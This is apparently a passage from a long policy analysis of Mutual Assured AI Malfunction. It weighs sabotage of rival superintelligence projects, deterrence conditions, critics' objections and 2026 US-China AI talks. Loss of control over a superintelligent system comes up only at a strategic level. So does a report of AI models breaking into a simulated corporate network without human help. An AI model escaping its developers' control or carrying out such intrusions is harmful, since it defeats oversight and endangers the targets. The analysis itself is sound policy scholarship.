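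3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program, as its precedent for covert sabotage. It argues that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and that states should get better at doing damage by cyberattack so that none of them has to escalate further.

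"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, argues that defending a data center against sabotage is impractical. No one can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long, adding several years, and could push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be hard, and expanding it later might be nearly impossible. Rivals could still recruit insiders, hack the facility or attack it before it was finished.

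This puts them at odds with Aschenbrenner, who wants American labs to prioritize keeping out Chinese intelligence over almost everything else. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, Hendrycks calls protection against a superpower "remarkably daunting" and much less important than protection against terrorists and insiders. He also thinks that too much secrecy would be destabilizing, because a rival that can't see into a project can't tell whether it has reason to attack and may assume the worst.

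The comparison with nuclear weapons is useful but limited. Under mutual assured destruction, each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither dares to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and his co-authors want similar understandings against fortifying data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that fortification could be dangerous because, if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left.

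Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens a response after an attack, MAIM threatens action before a project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A country that defies MAIM may lose only its AI project, a much milder punishment than the loss of cities that nuclear deterrence threatens.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a rough form of this standoff already exists, but that states have to maintain it. They say rivals should know in advance which projects would provoke sabotage and how far it might go. Countries should build large data centers far from cities, as they did with missile silos, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Controls on chip smuggling should keep large stocks of chips away from extremists, whom threats might not deter. States should also distinguish projects that could upset the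 balance of power from data centers that run chatbots, and inspections could help them do so. AI systems might carry out some inspections and report whether a facility follows the rules without revealing its code. Eventually, several states might share an off-switch for dangerous projects.

The clearest threshold for sabotage is an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic therefore doesn't cross it. But a private company could cross it without any government deciding to seek a monopoly, and Beijing might see little difference between that and a deliberate government bid.

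MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, which can make it hard to test. The moderator who featured *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, complained that the paper, like *Situational Awareness*, kept presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable. The criticism is fair, since Aschenbrenner both predicts and argues for a government project, and Hendrycks and his co-authors do the same with sabotage. Hendrycks acknowledged to Frazier that he was describing where the world might end up, not how China was thinking in March 2025.

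### When would sabotage pay?

A simple calculation makes the incentive easier to see. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance that the builder loses control and *q* the chance that it keeps control and gains a monopoly. Let *L* be what the rival loses in either case, *s* the chance that sabotage prevents that loss, and *C* the expected cost of retaliation. Sabotage pays when

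*s* × (*p* + *q*) × *L* > *C*

With *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.3, *L* = 100 and *s* = 0.5, the left side is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. Sabotage is the better choice if the expected loss from retaliation is below 20.

Suppose that a nuclear war would also be a loss of 100 for the rival and that the risk of war is the only drawback of sabotage. The rival then gains from sabotage as long as the chance of starting a war is below 20 percent. That threshold is alarmingly high because the calculation treats losing an AI race as being as bad as a nuclear war. The lower rungs of the ladder look attractive for the same reason. Covert sabotage with only a 20 percent chance of working would still be worth an expected loss of up to 8, and the victim might never find out who was responsible.

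Better safety research doesn't necessarily reduce the rival's incentive to sabotage. If it reduced *p* to zero, but every project that would have escaped control produced a monopoly instead, *q* would rise to 0.4 and the incentive would not change. China would benefit from American safety research only if it also had some assurance about how the United States would use the system.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study that kind of assurance. They point out that a rival may doubt whether AI can give any country a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If Beijing thought each of these about two-thirds likely, given the ones before it, it would put the chance of all three at roughly 0.3, the value of *q* in the example. If the United States could halve Beijing's estimate of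 the third, *q* would fall to about 0.15 and the threshold from 20 to 12.5. So the United States might reduce the danger considerably without winning China's complete trust. But promising good behavior would not lower *p*, because a country can't promise restraint on behalf of a system it no longer controls.

A rival would act on its own estimate of the threat, even if that estimate is wrong. Patell and Guest think that a perceived threat could raise the risk of a preventive attack even if a decisive advantage turns out to be technically impossible. Leaving AI to private companies would not necessarily reassure China. They cite research finding that Chinese military analysts, reacting to Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Public boasts can also add to the perceived threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum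 and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Patell and Guest find that estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict vary dramatically, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a group led by Zachary Burdette of RAND at the low end. Rendall and colleagues see reasons why a government might or might not act. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Cyberattacks might fail, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's data centers when nothing visibly dangerous is happening inside them. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to prevent a shift in the balance of power, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion could make the threat feel just as concrete. Taiwan adds to the danger because it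 makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

The calculation also leaves out the rival's other options. China could steal the American model or speed up its own work, and either might look better than sabotage. Theft would be especially tempting if the labs are as easy to spy on as Hendrycks believes.

### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't want the standoff to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja say it needs to hold for "some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. In the meantime, countries that want the benefits of more capable AI would have a reason to accept inspections, because openness would make rivals less likely to sabotage their projects.

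"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that if humanity eventually chooses to attempt a recursion, it should do so in a controlled setting, with long preparation and close oversight, and without a race forcing anyone to take large risks. Hendrycks told Frazier that, much later, states might permit a project with clear sharing of the benefits, or "something more multilateral".

This ending doesn't settle who would run the project or who could stop it, and it looks much like the international consortium that the paper passes over quickly at the start. It also partly resembles Aschenbrenner's offer to China, but he would have the United States set the terms after it had won. Hendrycks and his co-authors would have the great powers negotiate while each could still stop the others, which gives China a much better reason to trust the deal.

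### Competition without a monopoly

*Superintelligence Strategy* still supports competing with China. It recommends export controls and close tracking of advanced chips, more chip manufacturing in the United States in case a conflict cuts off supplies from Taiwan, and wider military use of AI, including drones and support for commanders. Hendrycks told Frazier that countries could compete in robotics, chips and drones instead of racing to superintelligence. He compared this to the later Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals but neither sought a nuclear monopoly.

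Hendrycks proposes chip controls for a different purpose than Aschenbrenner does. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, his main concern is keeping chips from terrorists and rogue states. He treats keeping them from powerful countries as a separate goal, which he calls "worth considering". Great powers can agree on the first goal because each wants to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Using the same controls to hold China back would be closer to the race he warns against.

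It is hard to distinguish competing from seeking a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities. But a country could gain a large advantage by making better chips and building more data centers, without using AI to improve itself or planning to dominate. If the American advantage in computing power turned into a lead of several years, Beijing might feel as threatened as it would by a Manhattan Project.

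## Whether threats of sabotage could keep the peace

Even if China had good reason to sabotage an American bid for superintelligence, that alone would not deter the United States from trying. Washington would also have to know what would provoke an attack, expect the attack to work, believe that Beijing would go through with it, and decide that the project wasn't worth the risk. In the spring of 2025, researchers at RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) doubted that MAIM could meet these conditions. MIRI is a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI, and IAPS is a think tank. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to all three in September.

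David Abecassis made the most systematic case, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He borrowed from the general theory of deterrence and listed seven conditions:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted step without crossing a red line.
2. Rivals can see when someone crosses it.
3. Rivals can explain clearly where it is.
4. They are able to carry out their threat.
5. They are willing to.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the project could gain.
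7. The government under threat responds to costs and benefits.

Barnett and Scher (2025) add in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that rivals have to detect a violation and respond within the "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level.

### Seeing the danger in time

MAIM's clearest red line is an intelligence recursion, and Abecassis objects that this is the latest possible red line. A recursion might move too fast for anyone to respond, and developers will approach it in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. An earlier line would also be hard to draw, because a model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, and developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

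A foreign government would know even less. Wildeford and Delaney's IAPS critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that a rival might misjudge a system's military value even if its developers worked in the open. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM depends on countries observing one another's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents acknowledge. METR's study of Anthropic supports him, because its estimates of the speed-up varied widely even with the company's cooperation. Chinese intelligence officers working from stolen documents would probably do worse.

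Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that rivals can't monitor without inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, but they say that governments could sharpen a vague line through talks and that early acts of sabotage would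 show where it lay.

They are right that a line can be vague and still deter, but the power grid is a poor comparison. Although nobody knows how large a blackout would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, everyone would know that it had happened. A rival might not know whether a recursion had begun.

Barnett and Scher raise a further problem that this reply doesn't solve. Once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with limited computing power. Governments might then have to delete those systems to regain warning time, and the deletion looks hard to verify. Countries could also lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Abecassis would likewise draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of chips, which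 rivals could see. But such a line would stop much of the ordinary AI work that MAIM is supposed to leave alone. So the critics have the stronger argument unless inspections come first.

### How much damage sabotage would do

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project, not stop it. Developers track training runs closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He admits that the sample is small.

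Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centers or move the training elsewhere. Copies of a model's weights could also survive the destruction of the data center that produced them. Michael Mazarr wrote the RAND critique with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats one of the critique's main points, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

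Hendrycks and Khoja answer that data centers and labs are hard to protect, and that the supply chain for AI chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses soon would fall behind its competitors.

Both sides therefore expect sabotage to delay a project, but whether the delay would be long enough depends on the size of the lead. On most public measurements, a six-month delay would erase most or all of the American lead, so China would only need to delay an American project long enough to catch up, rather than stop it. Abecassis's objection would be much stronger if the United States were two years ahead, as Aschenbrenner wants. China might also have to sabotage the project repeatedly, and Barnett and Scher wonder whether it would run out of methods as its targets improved their defenses. A delay can help make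 a system controllable only if somebody uses the time for safety research.

A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing a model's weights is a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft would be far less violent than a missile strike, but it would give a second government a dangerous system. It could therefore prevent a monopoly while making loss of control more likely.

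Newer AI models may make cyberattacks more effective. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-secured simulated company network without human help, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test had no active defenders. The same ability may also help defenders. Since the best models are American, the United States, the most likely target of sabotage, may also have the best help defending itself.

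### Whether the threat would be enough

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also question whether a government would have anything to lose by continuing its project despite the threat of sabotage. If a rival did sabotage the project, the government would lose much the same thing as if it had given the project up.

A little algebra shows how strong this objection is. Let *K* be the cost of the project, *G* the gain if it succeeds, and *s* the chance that rivals stop it. Giving up is worth zero, and trying is worth

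(1 − *s*) × *G* − *K*

So a government should try if the prize, *G*, is greater than *K*/(1 − *s*), where *K* is the cost of trying and *s* is the chance that rivals stop the project. Even if that chance is 90 percent, a prize worth more than ten times the cost justifies the attempt. At 99 percent, the prize must exceed a hundred times the cost, and supporters of a race might well value world dominance that highly. Fear of losing control would reduce *G*, but it would reduce it least for the governments most likely to race, because they fear it least.

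Rivals could threaten something worse than the loss of the project. With *K* = 1, *G* = 100 and *s* = 0.9, attempting the project has an expected value of 9. To cancel that out, rivals would have to impose a further loss of 10, ten times the project's cost, whenever they stopped it. Abecassis calls the threat to stop the project denial and the threat of further losses punishment. Most of MAIM's escalation ladder is denial. The top rung, which includes threats against things unrelated to AI, is punishment, and it carries a much higher risk of war. He allows that cautious leaders might be unwilling to spend a fortune on a project that would probably fail, even if its expected value were positive.

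Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state would press on regardless of the consequences. If one did, they argue, MAIM would still be useful. Rivals could push the state toward safer methods by tying their threats to the riskiest ones. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it rejected every demand, its rivals would have clear evidence of its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow a project, but a weaker case that MAIM would keep the peace, because the scenario ends with a confrontation between a state that has already fortified its project and rivals who are now sure of the danger.

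### Whether leaders would carry it out

Wildeford and Delaney think China might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. They cite the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja used the same threat as their example of a vague red line that works. That example undermines their case, because the third rung of MAIM's escalation ladder includes open cyberattacks on the power plants that supply data centers. If American threats have kept rivals from attacking the grid, they might also keep China from sabotaging an AI project.

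Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little reason to spy on rivals and prepare attacks, since that is their job even when the stakes are low. They also expect norms to change. Attacking a data center may seem outrageous now, just as mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd in 1930. When the RAND critics call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is self-defense against the real aggression, a bid for total dominance.

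This argument is convincing about spying and preparation, but less so about open attacks. A head of government would have to weigh the risk of retaliation before ordering one, and the victim would be unlikely to accept that it was self-defense. The precedents Barnett and Scher list don't help much either, because none of the targeted countries had a nuclear arsenal like China's or America's. They are the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's.

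The RAND authors most fear a war that starts by mistake. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near paranoia for a moment of danger that neither could reliably identify. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to take this seriously. Governments can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so they may disagree about who is ahead. A country that doesn't know a rival has already hacked its systems might also enter a crisis overconfident.

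Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection applies to races to superintelligence in general, and that MAIM would reduce the danger by giving states clearer red lines and gradual ways to escalate. They are right that the fear would exist without MAIM. But they expect early sabotage to warn the other side that it has crossed a line, while covert attacks are supposed to make a training run fail without revealing why. The developers may blame a technical fault and never realize they were being warned. To make the warning clear, the saboteur would have to reveal itself and risk retaliation.

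In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney roughly estimated the probability of each step in the argument for MAIM. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down after such a delay. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works. The same estimates imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. That is two such cases for every three in which MAIM works, though not all of them would lead to war.

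These are one analyst's guesses, and multiplying them may make MAIM look less promising than it is, because the result includes only cases in which China attacks. Deterrence works best if the United States expects sabotage and never starts to race. Delaney mentions that possibility but gives it no separate number.

### Why nuclear deterrence is calmer

Under nuclear deterrence, a country that waits is fairly safe, because it can still retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game theory paper from December 2025, makes the point formally. Let *V* be the value of winning a nuclear war, π the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of acting. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first strike pays only when

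*V* > (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

With *D* = 1,000 and *I* = 10, a strike with an even chance of success makes sense if the value of victory exceeds 1,020. If the chance falls to 1 percent, the value of victory has to exceed 100,000. Submarines and other hard-to-find weapons make a first strike pointless because they lower its chance of success. In a race to AGI, the country that waits has no such protection, because it loses whether or not the leader keeps control of the AGI.

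Wildeford and Delaney judge that MAIM lacks four features of nuclear deterrence: a nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible and easy to attribute, and all sides understand the arrangement. They think it may also lack three others: the victim's weapons would survive an attack, they would very probably get through, and nuclear weapons don't escape from their owners. Mazarr says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when neither side could gain from striking first, because it relies on first strikes.

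Hendrycks and Khoja find these comparisons with nuclear deterrence unhelpful. They argue that MAIM works by preemption, so it doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, or even certainty about who carried out the sabotage. They add that nuclear deterrence has lasted although reality never fully matched its assumptions. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects MAIM merely because it isn't nuclear deterrence, and the formal model supports their explanation of why a country that is behind can't safely wait. But the need to act early also makes MAIM dangerous, because a country relying on it has to act on a forecast, whereas a nuclear power can wait for proof of an attack.

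Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which is close to the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, and the United States would keep up with AI progress, improve its intelligence on Chinese programs and protect society against AI-related dangers. It would also disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, partly because it avoids disrupting American progress. Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centers to stay visible and vulnerable, so a government can't fully adopt both MAIM and Resilient Equilibrium.

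Mazarr's plan depends on his belief that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country ever gains an absolute advantage. If he is right, preemption would do terrible harm to prevent something that was never going to happen. If an intelligence explosion does happen, though, the hidden and hardened data centers he proposes would leave a frightened rival with little warning and only violent ways to respond. The acceleration at Anthropic makes it risky to count on gradual progress, although Mazarr also expects new discoveries to take years to turn into usable power. He also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing its own, but if China did the same, both countries would know less about each other's AI.

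### Limits that both sides might accept

Aschenbrenner doubts that countries would hold back voluntarily, and so do Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM. Barnett and Scher think sabotage could not replace an agreement for long. They consider the risk of war high whether countries threaten each other with sabotage or the United States runs a national project. They also warn that even countries that stopped fearing each other might rush to superintelligence for economic reasons.

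*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another game theory paper, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about restraint. It finds that under certain conditions a moratorium on superintelligence is in a country's own interest. But it identifies the lack of ways to verify an agreement as a practical obstacle, which is also a problem for MAIM.

Washington and Beijing have at least begun to talk about AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they held a dialogue on AI just before Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that during the visit the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They will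 also speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026), from the Russian state outlet, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the countries had launched the dialogue.

The United States and China agreed to hold what the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, though, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese statement simply says "AI". The incident channel could help with false alarms, because a government that suspected an AI attack could ask questions before it responded. But the agreement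 to exchange views doesn't limit what either country may build or give either the right to inspect the other's data centers.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI publicly proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

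The offer to cooperate suggests that competitors may sometimes consider restraint. But Kaplan's objection is another case of the red-line problem. If two American labs that want a limit can't yet agree on what to measure, hostile governments will find it harder still. And if only American labs kept to a limit, Chinese labs could use the time to catch up, as Aschenbrenner fears.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states won't rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would provide one. The September agreement came out of ordinary diplomacy, at a summit that also dealt with trade, so governments can start talking about AI without threatening each other's data centers. Inspections would be a much larger concession, and both governments may refuse them until they fear something worse.
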